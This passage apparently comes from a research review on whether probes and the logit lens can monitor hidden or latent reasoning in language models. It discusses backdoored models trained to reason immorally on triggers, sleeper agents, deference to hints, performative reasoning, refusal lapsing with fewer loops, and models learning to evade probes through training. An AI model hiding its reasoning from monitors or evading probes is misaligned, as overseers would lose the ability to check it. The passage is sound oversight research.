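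Forward chaining also needs problems in which the possible operations are known, every number is a single token, and no number occurs twice. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. The method would be hard to apply to logic puzzles, where many steps have the same result ("true" or "false"), or to reasoning that draws on facts the question doesn't mention.

### Changing the vectors

Forward chaining relies on the model handling a given type of step at the same position each time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe based this assumption on work by Cywiński and colleagues, who found that a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B stored the two intermediate results of three-step problems in its third and fifth vectors. In one example problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5, then each member recruits 2 more. The third vector held 8, the number of members after the first round, and the fifth held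 16, the number recruited in the second. The answer, 24, did not appear in any vector.

Cywiński and colleagues then overwrote these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate values and fell when the values were different. Overwriting the fifth vector with one that represented another value occasionally changed the answer to match, though much more often than overwriting it with a random vector did. The model could still read the original numbers in the question, which probably limited the effect.

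The researchers also removed the specific numbers from the question by averaging its activations over many versions of the same problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised its accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent normally. Vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well. The latent vectors therefore carry values that the model uses, but the model normally gets much of what it needs from the question.

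### Similar readings in models that don't need them

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) tested whether readable steps are specific to latent reasoning. The researchers trained GPT-2 on arithmetic using Coconut, CODI and two controls. The first control followed Coconut's training stages but used learned tokens instead of feeding back its own activations. The second was Coconut with its training stages in a partly random order. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy before and after the researchers removed its latent positions.

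| Model | With latent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens instead of vectors | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with randomised stages | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The lens decoded correct intermediate results more often from the model with learned tokens than from CODI, although removing those token positions lowered accuracy by only five points. In CODI, the readings alternated from one vector to the next, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of a working scratchpad. The randomised Coconut model's readings alternated similarly, yet it became more accurate without its vectors. An overseer with only the readings could not have told which models needed the decoded positions. Aswal and colleagues found the same problem with the supposed parallel search on logic puzzles, because the model with learned tokens showed that pattern too.

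They also report that, in every model, the match between each vector and the written step in the same position gets much worse at later steps. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But the measure works only if each vector holds one step, and the CODI model that Cywiński and colleagues studied stored its results in the third and fifth vectors. A model could therefore keep its steps in order and still score badly.

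In a causal test, Aswal and colleagues gave a model activations from a different question, then restored the original ones at selected positions. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together did more to bring back the original answer in Coconut and CODI than restoring the question. On the logic puzzles, restoring them had no effect. The evidence that the arithmetic vectors can steer the answer comes from this intervention, not from the lens.

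### Which steps survive in a longer chain

School problems rarely have more than a few steps, and different problems need different operations. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task that repeats one operation as many times as the researcher wants. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1) mod 50

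For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, s₁ is 4, s₂ is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, and s₃ is 23, the remainder when 37 × 6 + 1 = 223 is divided by 50. The only intermediate value the model has to compute is 37. Liang and Pan trained a small three-layer CODI model on this task, then trained linear probes to identify each value from the model's activations. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

On these two-step problems, the probes decoded the intermediate value, s₂, almost perfectly from all six latent vectors, but could not decode the last input, x₃, from any of them. The model keeps s₂ in the vectors, takes x₃ directly from the question, and combines the two when it answers.

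To test whether the model uses s₂, Liang and Pan swapped activations between problems that shared the last input but had different intermediate values. The table shows how often the model then gave the other problem's answer.

| Position of the swap | Other problem's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens latent mode | 90.1 |
| First vector | 80.1 |
| Second vector | 71.5 |
| Fifth vector | 0.5 |
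| Sixth vector | 0 |

A probe reads 37 from the sixth vector as easily as from the first, but only the early copies normally affect the answer. The later copies are still of some use. When the researchers stopped the model from reading any latent vector except the sixth, it answered 28 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 97 per cent when it could read only the second.

In three-step problems, both intermediate values were usually readable from the vectors, but in problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two were. This was still true with 31 steps, and mostly true when Liang and Pan varied the number of vectors between 1 and 20 or used models with up to seven layers. On long problems, someone reading the vectors would therefore see values from shortly before the end of the calculation, but not the earlier steps that led to them.

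Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the task discards. Multiplying a number by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives only five possible values, so the result carries little information about the starting number. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way. After a few steps, most of the early history no longer affects the answer, so the model can rely mainly on the last steps.

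If the modulus is a prime number, no step loses information and the answer depends on the whole history. With prime moduli, the intermediate values disappeared from the vectors, but the model also mostly failed at the task. Its accuracy on problems of up to 31 steps was about 9 per cent for the primes 41, 43 and 47, but 44 per cent for 50 and 91 per cent for 48. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100 per cent for 41 and 91 per cent for 47, though only 29 per cent for 43. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without modular arithmetic, in which each step looks up the next state in a table.

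The small model mostly couldn't do long calculations. This is mildly reassuring for oversight, because it means the model wasn't doing them in a form that the probes missed. Giving a model more vectors may not help it do them. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that Coconut and CODI become unstable in training as the number of vectors grows, and that the vectors collapse into similar states that carry less distinct content.

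### Matching vectors to written steps in larger models

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models with three billion and eight billion parameters. They compared each model's latent vectors with its activations when it wrote out its reasoning, rather than looking for particular numbers. They averaged a few neighbouring vectors to represent each step, then trained a linear map to turn this average into the activation at the end of the corresponding written step.

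Applying the map to the latent vectors raised their cosine similarity to the written-step activations by 0.61. When the researchers passed the latent vectors through the output layer without the map, the top token matched the written step 38 per cent of the time. They conclude that the latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the written steps.

Their baselines are too weak to support that conclusion. Activations at the end of written steps probably resemble one another whatever the question, so a map could score well by learning what such activations generally look like. Comparing each mapped vector with the steps of a different question would show how much of the match is specific to the question. The researchers compare the token match only with random guessing, but an equals sign would be a good guess for almost any arithmetic step.

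The causal results suggest that these models don't depend much on their vectors. Removing all of them changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Transplanting the vectors from another question changed 2.5 per cent, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95 per cent. Chang and colleagues still argue that the vectors transfer a plan, because 48.3 per cent of the transplants moved the model towards the other question's answer. If that figure counts any movement towards that answer, it is about what chance would produce.

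Adjusting one early vector in the direction that most increased the probability of a chosen answer changed 24.1 per cent of answers, more than twice as many as removing every vector did. Such an edit can exploit a direction that the model is sensitive to but doesn't normally use. In a separate experiment, moving the vectors slightly towards their mapped versions improved accuracy by about one percentage point across several tests. The map therefore seems to capture something useful, though this doesn't show that an overseer could use it to read a model's reasoning.

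### Why the vectors are readable

Coconut is easy to read with the logit lens because its latent vectors are final-layer activations and, early in training, the model returns to text after only a few of them. CODI passes each vector through a small extra network before reusing it, which makes the vectors less closely tied to text. For three of the four models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested, the top ten tokens held at least 90 per cent of the lens's probability on a typical problem. For CODI with Llama, it took 5,000 tokens to reach the same share, although the intermediate results still tended to rank first.

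The written solutions used in training seem to determine much of what the vectors contain. Coconut is trained on solutions that include the last step, and in the crossword example its last reading was 70, the answer. CODI is trained on solutions with the last step removed. In the team problem, its vectors held both intermediate results but not the answer, and in the medals problem, 390 appeared only when the model answered. One would expect this if the model learns to use the vectors in place of the particular steps written out in its training solutions.

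Liang and Pan tested the influence of written solutions more directly. Removing only CODI's alignment loss left the late intermediate values readable. When they also removed the written steps, so that the model learned only from answers, those values were no longer reliably readable. They conclude that learning to write the steps shapes activations that the model also uses when it answers from latent vectors. But they don't report the accuracy of the model trained only on answers, and the values may have disappeared because it wasn't doing the calculation.

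In the same study, an ordinary three-layer transformer with no latent vectors, trained only on answers without written solutions, developed a readable sequence of intermediate values at the positions of its input numbers. A five-layer version did not develop one. This task may make intermediate values easier to read, because they are the same kind of number as the answers and the model already has a token for each of them. A model that reasons about people or plans might have no such format for its intermediate states.

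Huginn is a more natural test because it was not trained to replace written steps with loops. If it worked step by step on short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, the 6 should become prominent before the 7, but Lu and colleagues did not find this. In most examples, the intermediate result and the answer changed places in prominence around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was checking one against the other. The researchers did not test this by changing activations.

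The weaker result on Huginn fits the idea that written solutions make latent reasoning readable, but Huginn is also bad at this task, answering only 19 per cent of about 2,000 such problems correctly. For sums this short, it may have recalled the answer or calculated it within a single loop, leaving no sequence of steps to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect the logit lens to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Testing that properly would require a looped model that reliably solves longer problems without writing anything down.

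## Detecting harmful reasoning in latent thought

The logit lens can show a number in a latent vector, but no single token represents a plan to cheat a friend. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, therefore trained probes to detect immoral reasoning in a small Coconut model without decoding its content. A probe on the first latent vector was right 89.4 per cent of the time, although the model's visible answers were about equally moral in the cases the probe had to distinguish. The experiment does not show whether the probe detected immoral reasoning or the token Ramjee used to trigger it.

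### Two triggers and four conditions

Ramjee first needed a model known to reason immorally. The training material, MoralChain, consists of 12,000 short social scenarios adapted from an earlier collection. Each gives a situation, a character's intention, a relevant norm, a moral action and an immoral one. GPT-4o added five steps of moral reasoning and five of self-interested reasoning about how to get around the norm. In one scenario, Jack has never repaid the $10,000 a friend lent him to start a business. In the moral steps, he decides to give the friend $12,000. In the immoral steps, he considers claiming that he gave the money to charity and persuades himself he owes nothing.

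Ramjee trained GPT-2 on 10,000 of these scenarios, replacing each written step with two latent vectors as in Coconut. Some prompts began with one or both of two new trigger tokens. The arming trigger was paired with immoral reasoning, and the release trigger was paired with an immoral action only when the arming trigger was also present. The last column of the table gives results for 1,000 new scenarios.

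| Condition | Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Moral | Moral | 94.2 |
| Armed | Arming | Immoral | Moral | 91.7 |
| Control | Release | Moral | Moral | 93.8 |
| Release | Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4 |

In a scenario where Mia's friends mock her sister, the armed model had Mia ask them to stop, while the release model had her join in. GPT-4o judged the actions and agreed with human labels on 92.5 per cent of a sample of 200, so the gap between the baseline and armed models is small compared with the judge's 7.5 per cent error rate.

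Ramjee defines a run as armed if adding the release trigger would make the action immoral. This lets researchers label runs without interpreting the vectors. But adding the trigger changes the prompt, so the model computes new vectors. The definition therefore describes how the model responds to two prompts. It would also fit a model that ignored its vectors and checked for both triggers when choosing an action.

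The tests used six latent vectors because this gave the clearest difference in behaviour. In the release condition, 43.7 per cent of actions were still moral with two vectors, and 18.3 per cent with ten. In training, six vectors replaced three of the five steps, and the model wrote out the last two. Ramjee's examples show only the final action. If the armed model also wrote out those two steps in the test, a text monitor might have detected the immoral reasoning without a probe.

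### Training where the outputs differ

A probe trained on immoral and moral outputs might only predict the output. Ramjee avoided this by training the probe on the release and control conditions, where the actions differ, and testing it on the armed and baseline conditions, where the actions are the same. A probe that only anticipated the action would do little better than guessing on the test conditions. Recognising the release trigger wouldn't help either, because it appears in both training conditions and neither test condition.

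Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each vector. The last column is calculated from the appendix's counts of right and wrong classifications for the same test.

| Latent vector | Training pair, accuracy (%) | Test pair, accuracy (%) | Test pair, AUROC | Test pair, accuracy from the appendix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 | 0.951 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 | 0.922 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 | 0.874 | 84.2 |
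| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 0.803 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 | 0.724 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 0.651 | 74.0 |

The two sets of test accuracies should be identical, but they differ by almost 16 points at the sixth vector, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both sets decline, but only the first supports Ramjee's statement that accuracy falls nearly to chance. In the appendix, the sixth probe still detects 563 of 1,000 armed runs and wrongly flags 83 of 1,000 baseline runs, an accuracy of 74%.

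Ramjee calls the pattern "plan then suppress", interpreting it as the model forming an immoral plan in the first few vectors, then dropping it in favour of the moral action it has to produce. The similarities between conditions fit this interpretation. At the first vector, armed runs were closer to release runs (cosine similarity 0.9987) than to baseline runs (0.9952). By the sixth, they were closer to baseline runs (0.9991) than to release runs (0.9948). Averaging all six vectors before probing lowered the test accuracy to 68.7 per cent, and Ramjee recommends that monitors concentrate on the earliest vectors.

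### A plan or a trigger

The design prevents the probe from relying on the release trigger, but not on the arming trigger. In the training pair, release runs have the arming trigger and control runs don't. In the test pair, armed runs have it and baseline runs don't, so a probe that responded only to this trigger would pass the test.

Ramjee found that adding the release trigger alone hardly changed the vectors, with a similarity to baseline of at least 0.9998. This counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the vectors register every odd token at the start of a prompt. But the release trigger is irrelevant to the model's task when the arming trigger is absent. The model does have to track the arming trigger, which determined the kind of reasoning it wrote in training and determines how it should respond to the release trigger. The vectors could therefore carry a learned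 signal that the arming trigger is present, without encoding anything about deception.

Such a flag can be very easy to detect. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) trained a GPT-2 Coconut model to answer logic puzzles wrongly when a trigger was present. Linear probes trained on labelled examples perfectly separated triggered from ordinary runs at every latent vector, although the puzzles had no moral content. A clustering method without labels scored an AUROC of only 0.555. The trigger also changed the answer, so the experiment is closer to Ramjee's training pair than to the test pair.

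The flag could also explain why accuracy declines. By the last vectors the model is about to choose an action, and armed and baseline runs lead to the same kind of action, so the model may no longer need the flag. Distance from the trigger is probably not the main reason, because a whole scenario already separates the trigger from the first vector, and the sixth vector is only five positions later.

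The probes also differ between vectors. At the sixth vector, release and control runs are about to produce opposite actions, so a probe can learn to separate them by the coming action. That probe would do badly on armed and baseline runs even if the sixth vector still held all the information in the first. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the model suppressed anything. Training a new probe on armed and baseline runs at the sixth vector would show whether the information was still there.

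Deception probes for ordinary text models have had related problems. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that one type of probe detects that a model is under deceptive instructions, whether or not it goes on to deceive. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that existing deception probes often raised false alarms on honest text, such as harmless sarcasm, that shared surface features with deceptive text.

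### Controls that would separate the two

One control would be to train the model with several arming triggers and keep one out of the probe's training data. A probe that had learned to recognise particular triggers would fail on the held-out one, while a probe for immoral reasoning should still work. But the model might convert all the triggers into a single internal flag, and then a probe that detected only the flag would also pass.

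Training a second model could settle that question. Its training would pair the arming trigger with moral reasoning, but the two triggers together would still produce an immoral action. If the probes transferred just as well in this model, they could not have been detecting immoral reasoning.

Researchers can also leave the trigger out of the probe's training data. Anthropic did this in 2024 with sleeper agents, text models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researchers averaged the model's activations over two small sets of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. In one version, the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Neither set contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour,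 but the probe's AUROC was above 0.99. Ramjee could build a direction from moral and immoral text in the same way and apply it to the armed runs. Those runs would still differ from baseline by a trigger, though, and Anthropic cautioned that the way the researchers inserted the behaviour may have made it unusually prominent in the activations.

The most realistic control would use immoral reasoning that arises without a trigger. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a comparable test for text models, in which probes are trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, and vice versa. This would be harder to arrange for latent reasoning, because Ramjee relies on the trigger to identify armed runs that have a moral output, and researchers would need another way to identify them.

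None of these controls would show whether the vectors affect the action, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on logic puzzles Coconut's vectors did not affect its answers. Ramjee could transplant the first few vectors of an armed run into a baseline run and have the model write out its remaining steps. If those steps became self-interested, the vectors would be carrying the immoral reasoning, since the prompt would contain no trigger. Probing the last token of the prompt would also show whether the armed state exists before latent reasoning begins. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* reports a similar case, in which an ordinary transformer completed its hidden computation while processing the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning.

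The results come from one small model that Ramjee trained to misbehave on cue, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Ramjee acknowledges that immoral reasoning may be less separable in larger models' representations, and that it might develop differently in a model without planted triggers.

### Reliance on a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) avoid the trigger problem while studying a milder fault, taking an answer from a hint. They used latent-reasoning models built on Llama 3.2 1B with CODI and with SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains each latent vector to match one written step. Every prompt they scored contained a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. Because every prompt contained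 a hint, a probe could not identify reliance just by detecting that a hint was present.

The released CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on arithmetic with hints than without, so the researchers fine-tuned them to use hints. CODI then solved 54.4 per cent of GSM8K problems without a hint and 94.5 per cent with one. The table gives average AUROCs for probes on the activations at the answer. The "new" columns cover a different set of problems of the same general type.

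| Reasoning | Arithmetic, same set | Arithmetic, new set | Commonsense questions, same set | Commonsense questions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Latent reasoning made little difference to the probe on arithmetic. On commonsense questions, probes for the latent models lost much of their accuracy on the new set, and the SIM-CoT probe's accuracy was close to chance. SIM-CoT trains each vector to match a written step, but this did not make the model easier to monitor. When the researchers used SIM-CoT's own decoder to turn its vectors back into text, the output on these questions was reduced to variations on "People".

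These probes relied mostly on the answer token. Ferreira and colleagues also tried probes restricted to the latent vectors, which mostly did better on arithmetic than a language model that read the same vectors through the logit lens. Scores were generally lower on commonsense questions. Ramjee's advice to watch the earliest vectors therefore may not apply to other models or other kinds of misbehaviour.

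A probe could also score well by estimating how difficult each problem is for the model, because when a model almost always follows a correct hint, the cases labeled as reliance are mostly problems it would have got wrong by itself. Running the probe on the same problems without hints would test for this. A probe for reliance should give uniformly low scores, while a probe for difficulty would still score the hard problems higher. The researchers decided against incorrect hints because the models rarely gave those answers without a hint, so the answer alone would have revealed reliance.

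### Recognising a harmful request

Researchers studying looped models have looked for harm in the user's request. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces the Ouro models, which repeat their layers four times by default. The Ouro researchers plotted the activations at the last token of each prompt along the directions in which those activations varied most. Harmful prompts separated more clearly from benign ones as the number of loops increased.

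A classifier can detect the difference much sooner. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier for harmful prompts scored 0.960 after a single loop of Ouro-1.4B and 0.982 at full depth. The two results are compatible because a plot of the largest variations can miss a smaller difference that a trained classifier detects.

The later study also finds that the model can still represent a request as harmful in conditions where it has largely stopped refusing. An overseer can therefore treat a high score from this classifier as evidence that the request is harmful, but would need other evidence to predict whether the model will help.

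## Labels for reasoning nobody can read

To train a probe, researchers need examples with known labels. A person can label a request as harmful or harmless by reading it, but a calculation that a model does over a row of dots leaves no readable record. Researchers have instead taken labels from tasks with known intermediate values, behaviour planted with a trigger, and readable reasoning that resembles the hidden kind. They have also used readouts that need no labels.

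### Known values, planted triggers and the vocabulary

Known intermediate values give the most precise labels. A researcher who asks a model to add 17 and 26, double the result and subtract 9 knows that the first sum is 43, and can train a probe on thousands of similar problems. But the label is based on the steps the researcher expects the model to take. The model could instead double 17 and 26 separately, add 34 to 52 and subtract 9, reaching 77 without computing 43. Keeping only correct answers doesn't remove such cases, because both methods give 77. Known values are also available only for tasks that a researcher can work out in advance, which excludes tasks such as planning to sabotage software.

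Researchers can plant a trigger for that sort of misbehaviour and use it to identify which runs to label. But a probe may learn to detect the trigger instead of the reasoning, as may have happened in the MoralChain experiment.

The logit lens needs no labels, as the filler pipeline showed, but it finds only what maps to words. Researchers still need known values to measure how often it is right. An overseer could use the lens to label examples for a probe, for example by marking every run in which "hide" ranks highly, but the probe would then miss what the lens misses.

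### Evidence from readable reasoning

The remaining option is to train a probe on readable reasoning, where labels are easier to get, and apply it to hidden reasoning. Concept vectors built from plain English also responded to text in a cipher, which is a little direct evidence that this can work. The larger studies below compare probes with text monitors, but all of them used models with readable reasoning, and none tested a probe on filler tokens, steganographic text or latent vectors.

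Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final response would be safe. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence, had the model respond from there, and used an automated judge to label the response. A linear probe then predicted the label from the activation at the end of the sentence.

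The table gives results on one set of harmful requests. F1 combines precision (the share of responses predicted safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that were predicted safe) at a single threshold. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Each text column shows the best score of any text method in that comparison.

| Model | F1: probe | F1: text | PR-AUC: probe | PR-AUC: text |
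|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the best F1 for all three models, but text classifiers had a slightly or clearly better PR-AUC for the two R1 models. The probe's F1 advantage on those two may come partly from a better threshold. In a smaller test, the probe also beat seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length.

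Some of what the probe detects is present before the reasoning starts. For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose from about 50 with none of the chain of thought to between 75 and 80 with all of it. A baseline that guessed at random in proportion to the labels scored 27. The early signal comes from the request, so an overseer could use it however the model reasons afterwards, but it gives no information about the reasoning itself.

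*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler label, the option that a model eventually chose on a multiple-choice question. A probe predicted that choice at each point in the reasoning. On MMLU exam questions, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 87.98 per cent of the time, averaged over positions. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 31.85 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The answer evidently isn't readable at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that encode it.

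A text monitor often couldn't identify the answer until much later. On one history question, the probe assigned over 90 per cent probability to one option before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. In *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where most of them work, the researchers add that they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

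As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24 per cent. They take this as evidence that their main probe reads the answer from the model instead of working it out itself. But a probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new questions however much it could compute. They have more convincing evidence from another test, in which they interrupted the model early and made it answer at once. The model often gave the answer it would have reached anyway.

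Without further training, the MMLU probes were right 67.77 per cent of the time on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B. Accuracy may have dropped because the models had not yet settled on an answer to these harder questions, rather than because the probes transferred badly.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether probes can be trained without real reasoning traces. They inserted passages from existing datasets into a template that asked the model whether the passage was harmful, and trained probes using the datasets' labels. They then used these probes to predict whether the model's own responses would be harmful. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on templates had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.972 for one trained on the model's own reasoning and responses.

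Those probes used max pooling, which keeps the highest value that each feature reaches across the tokens. With max pooling, templates did worse by 0.10 and 0.12 for the two Gemma models, but averaging across tokens closed most of the gap. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720 across all models and types of training data, compared with 0.925 for max pooling.

The researchers also ran the probe at every token and trained a second classifier on the trajectory of its scores, including where they settled and how much they fluctuated. In the 34 of 112 combinations where the probe alone scored below 0.70, the trajectory classifier raised the AUROC by an average of 0.217. Some of those probes did worse than chance. One scored 0.307 on a new dataset, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained on the original dataset reached 0.802, but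 reaching 0.933 required training one on labels from the new dataset. Transfer was also poor between some mathematics datasets.

In the cases most relevant to hidden reasoning, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. These cases made up 3 to 12 per cent of samples. The probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40 per cent of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless cases.

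### Nine harder tasks

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues designed nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor does poorly when the test data differ from the examples used to set it up. They also tested three kinds of probe and a simple word-frequency classifier, and the best of these beat the best GPT-5.2 monitor on six of the nine tasks. The word-frequency classifier uses only the text, so its successes are not evidence that reading activations helps, and it would have no words to count if the visible reasoning were a row of dots.

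Probes did especially well at predicting whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. To label a partial chain of thought, the researchers had the model continue it 50 times. They labelled it "yes" if at least 45 continuations ended within 20 to 60 tokens, and "no" if at least 45 went on for more than 200. They balanced the test set by length so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising long passages. Probes trained on other subjects had AUROCs above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles, while GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning would soon end in at least 93 per cent of cases, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

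Another task was to detect when a model had agreed with a user only because the user had stated an opinion. The researchers ran each question 50 times with the opinion and 50 times without it, then compared the answers. Their score is the share of positive cases correctly identified multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, so guessing gives about 0.25. On moral dilemmas, linear probes scored 0.81 and the best monitor scored 0.83. Both fell to about chance when the questions were instead about whether online comments were sarcastic.

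The AUROCs fell less, so part of that drop came from thresholds that no longer suited the new data. But the probes may have been detecting uncertainty rather than deference to the user, since models may defer more often when they are unsure. A measure of how uncertain the model was about its answer had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task, competitive with the best methods.

Researchers could use several of these labelling methods on hidden reasoning, because the methods depend on the model's behaviour and not on the text of its reasoning. For example, they could continue a run many times from a row of dots, or compare answers with and without a hint. But these labels describe the outcome, so a probe trained on them could predict that a model will follow a hint without showing how it decided to.

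### What transfer to a hidden channel requires

A probe trained on readable reasoning can work on unreadable reasoning only if the model represents the property in much the same way in both. This is more plausible for filler tokens than for latent vectors. The signal also has to be present at the positions where the probe is applied. Pooling helped over long written traces, but a latent-reasoning model may have only six vectors, and averaging them made the MoralChain probe worse.

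The probe must also rely on more than the wording. Activations over readable text reflect that text, so a probe can succeed by recognising alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this by comparing probes for harmful requests with classifiers that saw only the text. On prompts designed so that harmless requests also contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the probes' AUROCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifiers'. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. If a row of dots replaced the readable reasoning, a probe would lose whatever accuracy came from such cues in that reasoning.

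Researchers could test whether probes transfer between kinds of reasoning by using models like Dilgren and Wiegreffe's, which can answer after either written steps or latent vectors. They could give a model hints that sometimes change its answer, train a probe on the written mode, and test it on the latent mode. They would need to label each mode by whether the hint changed the answer in that mode, because a model might follow a hint in one and ignore it in the other.

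### When further training moves the signal

A probe that works on a hidden channel may stop working when the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update. When the update only stored the model's weights in fewer bits, at most 3.3 per cent of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning, between 43 and 54 per cent lost that much, and about one in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

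Most of the information was still in the activations but had moved. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the original probes without labels. The method runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the original probe. It repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the loss. Probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to roughly their original accuracy.

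In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, and a similar map restored it in all nine cases tested. The paper concludes that anyone using probes on a model still in training needs a regular procedure for recalibrating them.

Tsatsos found much less damage. After developers had turned base models into chat or reasoning models, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the original probes' AUROCs changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set. This conflicts with Duan's results less than it seems to, because both studies used the XSTest prompts, and Duan's most stable probes were the ones trained on them. Only 8 per cent of those probes suffered a large drop, compared with 57 per cent of probes that detected personal information. How long a probe lasts therefore depends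 heavily on what it detects, and nobody has measured this for hidden reasoning.

How well a probe works may also depend on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about a text's authorship. Probes at the positions of the text transferred well between models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the information was harder to decode after post-training in four of six model families, even with probes trained on the post-trained model. Hidden reasoning also takes place after the model has read the question, so it may be more like the last-position case.

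The label-free repair assumes that the old and new models compute similar things on the same prompt. If further training teaches a model to use filler tokens for reasoning it used to write out, the old model's activations at those tokens contain nothing that corresponds to the new computation. An overseer would then need new labels or a readout that doesn't require them.

### Why a probe should stay out of training

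A developer with a working probe could use it in training, by penalising the model whenever the probe detects bad reasoning, but the usual advice is against this. The penalty falls if the model stops reasoning badly, but it also falls if the activations change so that the probe no longer detects the bad reasoning. A low score after training is therefore much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about training directly on the chain of thought. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training can leave a model able to evade a fixed probe even though harmful and harmless outputs can still be told apart from its activations.

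One response is to keep retraining the probe as the model changes, and the same paper finds that such probes track the shifting representation. This is practical when people can label the model's outputs as harmful or harmless. With hidden reasoning, every round of retraining would face the same shortage of labels as the original training.

A developer can also create this pressure without an explicit penalty, for example by repeatedly discarding versions of a model that the probe flags. The pressure is weaker, but it still favours models that the probe fails to catch. A second probe kept out of all such decisions would be a better check, especially if its labels come from a different source, because two probes trained on the same planted trigger could both miss reasoning that arises without it.

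## Running probes as a monitor

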